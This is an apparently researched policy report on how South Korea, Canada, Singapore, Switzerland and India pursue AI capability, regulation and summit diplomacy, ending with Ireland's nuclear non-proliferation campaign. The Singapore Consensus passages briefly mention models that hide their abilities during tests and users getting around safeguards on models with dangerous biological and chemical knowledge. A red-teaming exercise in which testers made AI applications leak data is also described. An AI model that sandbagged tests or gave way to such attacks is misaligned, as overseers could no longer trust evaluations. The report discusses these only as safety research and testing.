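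Foreign companies without an office in South Korea need a local agent if they have a million daily users there, annual revenue above 1 trillion won, or AI revenue above 10 billion won. For a company with 1 trillion won in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.003% of that revenue. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3%, a share 1,000 times as large. Even with so small a fine, a big developer would probably obey a Korean order to stay on good terms with its customers and the government.

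Even this fine is mostly suspended for now. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate or fine companies only after serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents as seeking an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The duties have applied since January 2026, but ordinary enforcement will start in January 2027 at the earliest, and officials have said that they may extend the grace period.

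South Korean industry still complained about the AI Basic Act. In a December 2025 survey by the Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center in Washington, attributes much of this to unclear definitions and to duties that are the same for start-ups and conglomerates. Lee also reports the opposite complaint, that the Act does little for people harmed by AI. When xAI's chatbot Grok turned ordinary photographs into sexual images in January 2026, the Act could at most have required xAI to label the images and fined it for failing to do so. South Korea punishes the makers of such images under a different law.

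Members of the assembly soon tried to amend the Act. An Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counts nine bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate models that endanger national security or public safety, which could solve the problem that no model officially meets the threshold. Another would require companies to set an AI agent's permissions before it starts work. Others would relax the labelling rules.

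### South Korea's model programmes

The science ministry, which enforces the Act, also runs the country's main programme for building models. This national foundation model project ("foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose model) began in 2025 as a contest between teams of companies. The government supports the teams with chips and data and eliminates them in stages. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, whose model used a component that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are still competing, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027.

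South Korea's sovereign model project originally aimed to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that officials now accept the goal has become harder, especially since Claude Mythos showed how fast the leaders were moving. Because the target rises whenever the leaders improve, a team can make good progress and still fall further behind it.

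The ministry uses its own tests, but the Artificial Analysis index gives an idea of how demanding the 95% goal is. On that index, a Korean team would have needed a score of 55 in October 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached only 50. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, now speaks of bringing the models closer to the downloadable ones that people use around the world, which is a more realistic aim.

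#### A second programme

The government plans to start a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) frontier programme in March 2027. Bae says it will work on unsolved problems and defence against cyberattacks, while the older project spreads AI through industry and public services.

The June export order strengthened the case for building AI domestically. In August Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of the presidential AI council, warned that such controls could return at any time and that unequal access to the best models could open gaps between nations, according to Nam (2026) in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. In July Bae had also promised a Korean model for cyber defence by the end of 2026. The ministry would make it by training existing Korean models on security data, according to Park Chan-kyong (2026) in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*. This is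 much quicker than building a model from scratch, but the result will depend on how good the existing models are.

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that South Korea needs both large AI programmes. Lee argues that if the frontier programme succeeds, companies and public bodies will prefer its model, leaving the older project with little purpose. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University notes that the older project was also meant to produce a frontier model. Choi wants the government to define the new goal properly, consider upgrading the models it already has, and avoid paying twice for the same data.

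These criticisms are convincing about the training of large models. A hospital or tax office that wants a cheaper model to run on its own computers could get one by distilling the frontier model, without a second national contest. Keeping both programmes makes more sense as insurance, because the frontier programme may well fail. Its budget is almost twice what private investors put into all Korean AI companies in 2025, but less than 3% of Leicht's yearly estimate for an allied frontier project. Chinese developers have come closer to the leaders than their spending would suggest, so the Korean sum could still buy a useful model.

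The programme may also test the Basic Act. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply some 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and companies. Even if the chips were only as fast as H100s, a tenth of them could perform more than 10²⁶ operations in less than four months. The ministry might then have to decide whether a model it had paid for was dangerous enough for the Act's safety duties to apply.

#### Accelerator and brakes

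In September 2026 several leading AI companies were talking about slowing development. Bae rejected this for South Korea. In *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'”*, Park Jong-jin (2026) reports the minister's argument that a leading country that moderates its speed is in a very different position from one that slows itself down while trying to catch up. Bae wrote that South Korea should press the accelerator on research and use, and have brakes that work.

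The first half of this argument is reasonable. No Korean model is at the frontier, so a Korean pause would hardly reduce the danger from the most capable models, and the country would bear the whole burden. But the argument weakens as South Korea gets closer to its goal, and with $3.5 billion it is making a serious attempt to reach it.

South Korea's work on AI safety is short of money. Park Jong-jin's *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데* (2026) gives figures that the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee obtained from the ministry, which plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to one. The smaller sum is about $22 million, at most a quarter of what the British institute had in 2025. Increasing it tenfold would take only about 4% of the money for performance and infrastructure, so South Korea did not have to spend this little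 on safety in order to catch up.

### Why Canada's bill failed

Canada published the first national AI strategy, in 2017, and much of the science behind today's models comes from its universities. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal worked on neural networks, and Richard Sutton in Edmonton worked on training by trial and error. American companies bought many of the resulting start-ups and hired the researchers.

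Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022. It would have set requirements for "high-impact" systems. The Korean Act uses the same term and lists the areas that count, but the Canadian bill left the criteria to later regulations. A critic quoted in National Magazine's *Canada's AI strategy* says the main complaint was that AIDA left almost everything to regulations, so no company could tell whether it would comply.

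ChatGPT appeared five months after the bill. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems, so Parliament had to consider a substantially different law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* says that critics found the bill vague and objected that the government had not consulted the public while drafting it. Parliament had still not passed the bill when the session ended.

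South Korea's Act was also vague in places, and its first version dates from 2021, but it combined obligations for companies with money and support. Canada put the obligations in the bill and kept its AI spending in the budget, so supporters of Canadian industry could take the money and oppose the law. Michael Geist, a law professor in Ottawa, described Trudeau's combination of large spending promises and ill-considered legislation as a "mish-mash of incoherent policies" that confused the industry and frustrated civil society (Geist, 2025).

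### The 2026 strategy

Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau in March 2025, appointed Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon. Their strategy, *AI for All*, came out on 4 June 2026, eight days before the American export order. Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, lists its main targets:

| Target | Date |
|---|---|
| Up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work opportunities for young Canadians | 2031 |
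| Up to 250,000 new jobs through the use of AI | 2031 |
| A "world-leading" supercomputer in Canada | 2031 |
| 60% of businesses using AI, up from 12% | 2034 |

Most of these concern the use of AI. Raising adoption from 12% to 60% in eight years, or six percentage points a year, is ambitious for a country where most companies are very small, but it does not require a Canadian frontier model.

Much of the public money for computing dates from before Carney. The 2024 budget set aside C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing power. In December 2024, the government promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, the country's best-known developer. Carney's first budget, in late 2025, included C$925.6 million for sovereign AI infrastructure, but paNOW reports that C$800 million of this came from funds the government had already allocated, which leaves about C$126 million in new money.

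Meta alone plans to spend C$13 billion on one data centre in Alberta, six and a half times as much as the C$2 billion. Canada is paying for a public supercomputer so that it has computing power under its own control, since Meta, an American company, will decide who can use the Alberta centre. But the leading companies are adding computing power so quickly that a machine that looks world-leading in a 2026 plan could be quite ordinary by 2031 unless the government keeps enlarging the design.

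According to Ha's report, the strategy gives little detail about how the government will protect Canadians. The Council on Foreign Relations collects similar objections: most of the measures are voluntary, nobody is responsible for coordinating national security across the strategy's six parts, and the plan assumes that teaching people about AI will make them trust it. Just Security goes further and says the strategy fails to address many of the more serious risks, above all those of artificial general intelligence, but concedes that middle powers have little control over that danger.

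Canada opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 to study such risks, with C$50 million over five years. Its budget of about C$10 million a year is a twelfth of the British institute's. The institute mostly funds and carries out research, and it has no legal right to examine a developer's model. Canada's influence on AI safety probably owes more to Bengio, who chairs the international scientific report on AI risks, than to any Canadian government body.

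### Carney's case for acting together

Carney set out the foreign policy behind these plans at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He argued that great powers now use trade, finance and supply chains as weapons. A middle power that negotiates alone with one of them is weak and has to accept what it is offered, he said, and middle powers that compete for favour weaken each other. Together, they have more to bargain with and can share the cost of becoming less dependent.

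Carney proposed "variable geometry", meaning different groups of countries for different problems, rather than one fixed alliance. In AI, the aim is to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the great powers and the largest cloud companies.

Groups of this kind are easy to start, because Canada and Germany, for example, can share computing plans without first agreeing about farm trade. They are also easy to leave, because a government under American pressure could drop out of an AI project and lose little else. The groups may therefore be weakest when their members need them. Long contracts or jointly owned companies would hold them together better than declarations.

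#### Germany and Cohere

Canada's partnership with Germany is the main test of the idea so far. The two governments agreed on a digital alliance in December 2025, and early in 2026 they agreed to work more closely on AI, including secure computing and research. Hogg (2026), in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*, reports that Solomon presented the partnership at a Montreal conference in September.

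The companies have gone further than the governments. In April 2026 Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announced plans to combine. Both sell mainly to businesses and public bodies that want to keep control of their data. Together they would have customers on two continents and could spread research costs across a larger customer base. But neither was close to the frontier, and the combined company would still not be a large developer. Germany would also give up some independence, since its public bodies would rely on a company with Canadian roots. The merger makes sense as a route to sovereign AI only if Germans think Canada is much less likely than the United States to cut them off.

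In September Carney named four countries at the "forefront" of AI: France, Canada, China and the United States. In *Canada's place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026), Sean Mullin, a former adviser in the prime minister's office, puts the United States and China far ahead of the others and says Canada and France might belong to the next tier. Mullin's description is better, and Carney's own argument for partnerships depends on it, because a country at the front would need partners much less.

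Canada's AI strategy does less with the idea than was promised in the Davos speech. *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, objects that the strategy treats AI largely as a domestic economic matter while other governments treat it as a contest for power.

### Targeted laws or a general one

David Lametti was justice minister when the government introduced AIDA and is now Canada's ambassador to the United Nations. In an interview that the Council on Foreign Relations published in November 2026, he says the bill was "edging more towards the European model". Canada now builds its own capacity, legislates against particular harms, and forms coalitions on particular issues.

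Lametti's reasons are largely about power. He does not want Canada to rely on cloud companies "south of the border", and he sees "the real digital divide" as the one between a handful of companies and every government, even the American one. A broad law does not narrow that gap in computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that AIDA's failure shows how hard it is to write one law for a technology that keeps changing.

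CIGI's *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* argues that the Canadian market, unlike the EU's, is too small to make foreign companies follow local rules. Another layer of rules might mainly hurt Canadian firms, since 85% of the country's technology companies have fewer than ten employees and no compliance staff.

Some Canadian provinces already have rules that cover AI. Osler's *Finding the balance* points out that Quebec gives people rights when companies make fully automated decisions about them, and that since January 2026 Ontario employers have had to disclose when they use AI to screen applicants. A job applicant in Toronto therefore learns about the AI much as one in Seoul should, but applicants in other provinces may not. Lawyers expect the next federal laws to deal with privacy, deepfakes and children's data, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial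 Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*.

The critic in National Magazine replies that regulating AI through several laws on related subjects "won't work", because companies will have to reconcile conflicting rules and prepare separate safety assessments for different platforms. A small firm could find that harder than complying with one general law. He also thinks Canada may try again to pass a general law.

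A more serious weakness of targeted laws is that they can leave the gravest risks unaddressed until harm occurs. Parliament can ban sexual deepfakes because the harm is already visible. But a model that can break into company networks is dangerous before anyone misuses it, and no law on privacy or children's data would require its developer to test it or report the results. Canada relies on voluntary promises such as the Paris Call to address such dangers.

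South Korea's example weakens CIGI's point about market size, because it legislated with a smaller economy than Canada's. South Korea has not yet shown that foreign developers will comply when compliance is expensive, since its duties are light and it has put off the fines. But Canada's hesitation seems to have more to do with its dependence on American trade. In June 2025 the Canadian government dropped a tax on digital services two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. After that experience, it will think carefully before placing duties on the same companies.

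### What each state gained and gave up

| Aim | South Korea | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up | Two model programmes, one with 4.7 trillion won | Public computing, support for Cohere, a partnership with Germany |
| Governance leadership | Hosted a summit and passed an early general law | Coalitions, and scientists with worldwide influence |
| Precaution | Binding duties, with small fines that it has postponed | Laws on particular harms; no duties for frontier developers |

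South Korea gained a legal basis that it can strengthen by amendment, which is much easier than starting again. The Act has not visibly held back the country's attempt to catch up, but it has hardly restrained anyone yet. For now, South Korea has given up most of the protection the Act promises. Ending the grace period first for the few developers whose models pass the compute threshold could restore some of that protection without burdening start-ups.

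Canada avoided a law that few people liked and kept its freedom to respond to new harms, but it gave up any legal right to know what developers have found out about the models Canadians use. It is hard to see what Canadian industry gained in return. Canadian AI companies attracted far more private investment than Korean ones in 2025, but the Korean Act was not yet in force, so the lack of a similar law in Canada cannot explain the gap.

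South Korea and Canada regulate AI more similarly than their laws suggest. In November 2026 South Korea's presidential AI council decided to put amendments to existing laws ahead of new ones. Ha Jung-woo told the council that the Basic Act would guide each ministry as it wrote its own rules, according to the Electronic Times (2026). This resembles Canada's approach, with the addition of a common framework. Cohere already works under a general AI law because it sells in Europe and signed the EU's Code of Practice, as Aleph Alpha did. In Canada, as in Britain, a short law that applied only to frontier developers and accepted their European reports would add little to their work and would not affect firms with ten employees. The American government might still object, which seems to be the main constraint on Canada's choice.

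## Singapore and Switzerland: small states as hosts and brokers

Singapore has about six million people and Switzerland about nine million. No large AI developer would redesign its products to stay in either market, and neither state can pay for a frontier model. They have tried to gain influence more cheaply by writing guidance and tests that others can use, building modest models, and hosting meetings that rivals will attend.

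### Singapore's voluntary frameworks

Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, revised it in 2020, and added one for generative AI in 2024. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched a third, for AI agents, at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) summarises the four parts of the framework for agents. Under the framework, a shop that wants an agent to handle refunds should first limit the risk, for instance by capping the size of a refund and keeping the agent out of the payroll system. It should then name the people who answer for the agent and decide which actions need their approval. Third, it should put technical controls in place, such as testing before launch and monitoring afterwards.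 Finally, it should tell users what the agent can do and what they have to check themselves.

Companies don't have to follow Singapore's framework for agentic AI, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that they remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A shop, for example, would still be responsible if its agent paid the wrong customer.

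Singapore does pass some binding laws on AI. In October 2024 its parliament banned deepfakes of election candidates. A Singaporean law on frontier models would have little force, but the government could easily impose duties on banks and employers that use AI in Singapore. By choosing guidance instead, it gave up some protection, presumably to remain attractive to companies.

#### AI Verify and its use abroad

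Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a set of software tests and checklists, in 2022 and made it free to download and modify in 2023. A company runs the software on its own model and data. The tests check, for example, whether a loan-scoring model makes more mistakes about one group than another, whether small changes in the input alter the result, and which inputs affected the result most. The company fills in a checklist and supplies documents for questions that software cannot test, such as whether it has put somebody in charge. AI Verify originally worked only on models that classify or predict. A companion tool, Project Moonshot, added tests for language models in 2024.

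AI Verify sets no pass mark, and the company chooses which model and data to test. It can help a careful company find faults in its model, but no company has to use it.

There is reasonable evidence that other countries have taken up Singapore's work. In 2023 Singapore and the American standards institute NIST published a table matching AI Verify to NIST's framework for managing AI risks, so that companies could reuse work done for one when applying the other. In February 2024 ministers of the then ten-member Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed a guide to AI governance that closely follows the four-part structure of Singapore's 2020 framework. Few countries of Singapore's size have shaped a text for a whole region. But the guide is also voluntary, and the governments that endorsed it will not necessarily make anyone follow it.

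Google, Microsoft and IBM joined the foundation that maintains AI Verify, but this is weaker evidence because a company can join without testing any of its products.

### Models for neglected languages

In December 2023 Singapore committed S$70 million (about US$52 million) over two years to language models for Southeast Asia. The main result is SEA-LION, a family of models for languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, which the leading developers' models had handled less well than English. The first versions were small models trained from scratch. AI Singapore, the national programme in charge, later found it cheaper to train other developers' published models further on regional text. It has used models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, and more recently one from Switzerland.

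This keeps Singapore independent of any single supplier, but each improvement depends on someone else publishing a better model. If the American and Chinese companies stopped publishing models, the Swiss model would be a weaker substitute.

#### Apertus

The Swiss model is Apertus, which the federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne (ETH Zurich and EPFL) and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Mistral and Alibaba let people download finished models, but Apertus is fully open because the Swiss team also published the training code, the intermediate versions and the means of rebuilding the training data. Anyone with enough computing power could check how the team made the model.

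*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English. They used only openly available material and respected websites' requests that AI companies not collect their text. If a site had such a request in place in January 2025, they also removed copies that others had collected in earlier years. To stop the models from memorising their sources, the team did not train them to predict some of the tokens in each passage, which left gaps in anything they might otherwise have recited. The method worked even on passages that appeared 128 times.

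By the usual formula, training the larger model took about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The job used some 6 million chip-hours over roughly three months. With the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, it would have taken about three and a half hours.

The electricity alone cost more than a million Swiss francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*. The wider research programme received 20 million francs from the body that runs the federal institutes, as well as computing time (EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*). Renting the chips for the larger model would have cost $15 million, assuming a price of $2.50 per chip per hour. A small rich country can afford a model like this, but it needs American permission to buy the chips. SATW notes that Switzerland was lucky to have bought its own before the United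 States restricted exports. In January 2025 a new US rule left Switzerland off the list of most trusted chip customers, but Washington withdrew the rule in May.

Apertus is far behind the leading models. In Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, an engineer at the Swiss company Artificialy estimates that it was about two years behind the best American models at its release. It was also well behind models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. The team released an improved version, Apertus 1.5, in July 2026, and the Zurich agency Liip tried it in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* reports that Apertus's score on one measure of answer quality rose from 40% to 59%, while that of the OpenAI model used for comparison rose from 70% to 87%.

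Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that full openness rules out some data and that performance suffers. This is true, but it probably doesn't fully explain Apertus's performance. Course notes published under the name tsamardzic list Apertus at 65% to 68% on a widely used test of general knowledge, and versions of Olmo, a fully open American model less than half its size, at 80% to 86%. The comparison favors Olmo a little, because its top-scoring version works through problems step by step before answering, and Olmo's developers did not follow the same strict data rules. Still, the Swiss could probably improve Apertus a good deal without making it less open.

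Apertus does have satisfied users. The canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate administrative documents, including sensitive papers from its migration office that it would rather not send to a foreign company. By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but its community manager knew of only about 70 organisations outside the project that were using it. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in a statement from the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". It would be a failure as an attempt to catch up, but it looks like good value as sovereign AI for translation and research and as training for Swiss engineers.

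### Swiss law without an AI act

The Apertus team did more to comply with the EU's AI Act than Swiss law required. In February 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided against a general AI act. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025) announced that the government would instead ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and make the necessary changes to existing laws. Switzerland signed the convention the following month.

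The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a binding AI convention that leaves a great deal for each country to decide. Homburger's *Swiss AI regulation tailored rules instead of a Swiss AI Act* explains that the convention covers AI only where human rights, democracy or the rule of law are at stake. The convention bans no particular use of AI but asks governments to consider whether any bans are needed. It sets no separate duties for frontier models.

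The Swiss bill is meant to cover transparency, data protection, discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The government had planned to publish a draft for consultation by the end of 2026, but Swiss OFCOM's *Artificial intelligence* now gives the date as spring 2027. Parliament then has to pass the bill, and 50,000 citizens can force a referendum, so new duties are probably years away. In Heimann's *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, Angela Müller, who campaigns for AI regulation, blames intensive lobbying for the delay.

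The delay has harmed the Swiss less than it might have. Swiss data protection law already lets people ask for a human to review a fully automated decision, Swiss companies that sell in the EU have to follow the AI Act there, and the EU has postponed its own rules for high-risk uses until December 2027. After that date, a job applicant rejected by software in Basel may well have fewer rights than one a few kilometres away in Germany. Despite its size, Switzerland could prevent this by applying the same rules to its own employers.

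### How a broker gains influence

A broker gains influence by linking groups that do not deal with each other directly. *Brokerage in the Black Box* applies the idea to "technological swing states", which have technical skill and good relations with both the United States and China but cannot force anyone to adopt their rules.

The theory starts from the fact that nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, even with complete access to it. People who need to trust a model therefore have to rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and incident reports. The paper compares this with medicine, where regulators approved drugs based on trials and monitoring even when nobody knew exactly how the drugs worked. This creates an opportunity for a third country whose procedures both rivals trust.

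Singapore's strategy, in the paper's terms, is "selective alignment". The country works with the United States on some matters, China on others and the EU on still others, without joining any camp. This is easier for Singapore than for South Korea because testing standards are much cheaper to change than South Korea's chip factories, which cost billions and depend on both American equipment and Chinese customers.

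All this shows that Singapore is well placed, but not that it has changed what the great powers do. The paper describes Singapore's cables, data centres and frameworks, but no case in which Washington or Beijing relied on what Singapore said about the other's models. It also explicitly makes no claim of a simple link between a state's position and its leverage.

A broker is also less useful when the rivals are willing to talk directly. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Switzerland hosted but did not take part. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at a meeting in Peru that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, without needing a third country to arrange it.

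### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's best claim to be a broker is the research agenda from an AI safety meeting it hosted on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, scientists from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and members of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. The physicist Max Tegmark, one of the organisers, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit had given the false impression "that people don't agree about AI safety".

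The result was *The Singapore Consensus* (2025). A committee of eight, two of them from Tsinghua, wrote the draft and revised it after several rounds of comments. It sorts research into three areas:

- assessing risks, for example by testing models for dangerous abilities
- building systems that do what their designers intended
- controlling systems after release, by monitoring them and stepping in when necessary

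Participants agreed on which problems deserve work. They did not promise money, data or access to models.

Americans and Chinese could both take part because they came as individuals, without binding any government or employer, and because the text left out AI policy. They also had something to gain. The document cites Boeing and Airbus, which compete but share safety information because a crash is bad for both. An engineer at Alibaba and one at Anthropic would both benefit from a better way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test, and neither would have to reveal how to build a better product.

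Some safety research is harder to share. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes the model more valuable, so a company may prefer to keep the method to itself.

Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with contributors from 13 countries. The resulting document, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse that developers do not prevent. A companion report, which draws on guidance from the United States, China, the EU and Singapore, sets out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

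The lists of contributors show where Singapore has made progress. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came mainly from universities and research institutes. In 2026 people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group contributed, as did two from a research institute under China's industry ministry. Neither list includes anyone from an American federal agency. Singapore has therefore linked scientists and, increasingly, companies, but not yet the American and Chinese governments, which have the most trouble checking each other's promises.

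### India and the New Delhi summit

India, with 1.4 billion people, is not a small state, but it has also tried to act as a broker. *Brokerage in the Black Box* credits it with "normative intermediation", or persuading others to see a problem differently. India belongs to the Quad, a security group with the United States, Japan and Australia, and also claims to speak for poorer countries. When it chaired the G20 in 2023, it steered discussion of AI away from security and towards development and inclusion. The theory is that once such language becomes standard, powerful states have to use it to look legitimate.

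India called its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and concentrated on access to AI and its benefits for ordinary people. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration, though the American delegation also rejected global governance of AI at the summit. India had found wording that both powers could accept, which France had failed to do a year earlier, but the declaration was voluntary and did not require either power to change anything.

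A promise from developers may prove more useful. Several leading companies said they would publish anonymised data on how people use AI and would test their models in more languages. Testing in more languages improves safety because safeguards that work in English may fail in Hindi or Thai. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran an exercise in which people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data, and it reported inadequate protection across languages. India and Singapore can help with this testing because they have people who speak the languages, and American developers may not think to check for these failures.

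### What the summits have committed anyone to

| Summit | Who backed the main text | Most specific promise |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Some governments and developers agreed that governments should help to test models before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | Sixteen companies would publish safety frameworks and name a level of risk at which they would stop |
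| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and the EU, but not the United States or Britain | $400 million for a foundation for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Developers would publish data on use and test in more languages |

Hosts have largely controlled the agenda but have had much less control over results. In little more than two years, the subject moved from catastrophic risk to investment and then to development, and each change matched the host's priorities. None of the main declarations was binding, and the most specific promises came from smaller side groups, usually involving companies.

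The effect of those promises depended largely on the follow-up after each summit. Britain had a testing team ready to take up the Bletchley agreement. Nobody had a similar job after Seoul, and France let several companies miss the deadline for their safety frameworks. Such lapses are likely when the host changes every year, because each host wants its own theme and gets little credit for enforcing promises made under the previous one. Singapore avoids the problem by holding its own meeting with much the same organisers, who can update the same document each time.

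Switzerland will host the next summit, the Geneva AI Summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to Swiss OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help shape the programme and win support for it. The main event should cost about 6 million francs, and sponsors will have no say over the agenda or the political results (Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

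Six million francs is very little to spend for the attention of dozens of governments, even if they reach only a modest agreement. The cheapest useful step at Geneva would be to ask every company that made a promise at Seoul or New Delhi to report publicly on whether it kept it. Since the Seoul signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu as well as American companies, neither China nor the United States could easily complain of unfair treatment.

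### Can a broker take a position?

A host that wants everyone to come has reason to avoid demands that would keep anyone away. On this view, a broker gives up precaution in exchange for influence, because any serious limit on frontier AI would offend at least one of the two powers that build it.

Swiss policy seems to bear this out. In July 2026 Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, called for international rules to be as lean as possible (*Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*, 2026). By October members of parliament from every political group wanted the Geneva summit to focus on global AI risks (Schurter, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, 2026). In November the government opposed a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the concern (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026). But the government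 also prefers light rules at home, where it doesn't need to please a great power. Its caution about Geneva may owe more to its general dislike of regulation than to its role as host.

Switzerland has also raised some subjects that might offend. At a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, Rösti spoke for some forty countries and named arbitrary surveillance as a threat (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)), which is unlikely to have pleased China. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is blunt too. It finds that users can consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt those methods. Chinese and American contributors put their names to it, which suggests that a broker can publish unwelcome findings if scientists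 reach them together.

Findings are easier to agree on than limits, but Switzerland has helped to broker limits before. A small private committee of Swiss citizens, which later became the Red Cross, drafted rules for treating wounded soldiers, and in 1864 the Swiss government invited other states to Geneva to consider them. Twelve states signed a binding convention within weeks, partly because it protected each side's soldiers equally and gave neither side an advantage. A rule on reporting dangerous AI incidents might be similarly even-handed. A limit on how capable a model may become would be much harder to agree on, because the leading developer would lose more than those behind it.

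## Restraint led by states without the technology: nuclear treaties and a proposed AI coalition

In 1958 Ireland had no nuclear weapons and belonged to no military alliance. That year its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began a campaign at the United Nations that led a decade later to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). In late 2025, authors at two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, proposed that middle powers work together to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. The Irish campaign is an encouraging precedent, but the superpowers had their own reasons to accept the NPT, and it is much less clear why they would accept a ban on superintelligence.

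### How Ireland won over the superpowers

Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons in 1958, and France was close to getting them. Aiken thought that each new nuclear state would make war more likely, and warned that a small country or revolutionary group with a bomb could set off a world war. Talks on disarmament had stalled, so he proposed a smaller step, under which countries with nuclear weapons would not give them to others and countries without them would not make any.

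The main obstacle was NATO, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, a history of the campaign with documents from the Irish archives. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States wanted to reassure its European allies by sharing control of some nuclear weapons with them. A rule against spreading the weapons might have prevented this. In October 1958 Aiken had to withdraw his draft resolution and settle for a vote on one paragraph, which said that more nuclear states would endanger peace. It passed by 37 votes to none, but 44 countries abstained, including most of the West. The Soviet bloc, which badly wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany, voted in favour.

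American officials also doubted that anyone could enforce such a rule. In a conversation recorded in a State Department telegram signed by Dillon, the Irish argued that fear of being caught would deter the Soviet Union from secretly passing weapons to its allies, even though verification was practically impossible. The Americans replied that the Soviet Union had a long record of defying UN resolutions.

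Aiken also faced criticism at home, where the opposition complained that "a tiny country" had no business lecturing the great powers and would make enemies in Washington. The prime minister supported Aiken, who brought the subject back to the UN every year. The General Assembly passed Irish resolutions in 1959 and 1960, but the second asked only for temporary and voluntary measures. In November 1960 the State Department was still so worried about the effect on NATO that it told its diplomats to warn Britain and other allies of the danger.

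The American position changed after John F. Kennedy became president in 1961. By that autumn, both superpowers had mentioned the idea in their own disarmament plans. The Irish delegate Seán Ronan described the final negotiations in a confidential report to Dublin, *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1961). Ireland showed its draft to both sides before the session and adjusted it to suit them. Under the draft, nuclear states would not relinquish control of their weapons, so the United States could keep bombs in West Germany as long as Americans controlled them. To please the Soviet Union, Ireland moved the mention of inspections from the main demand to the introduction.

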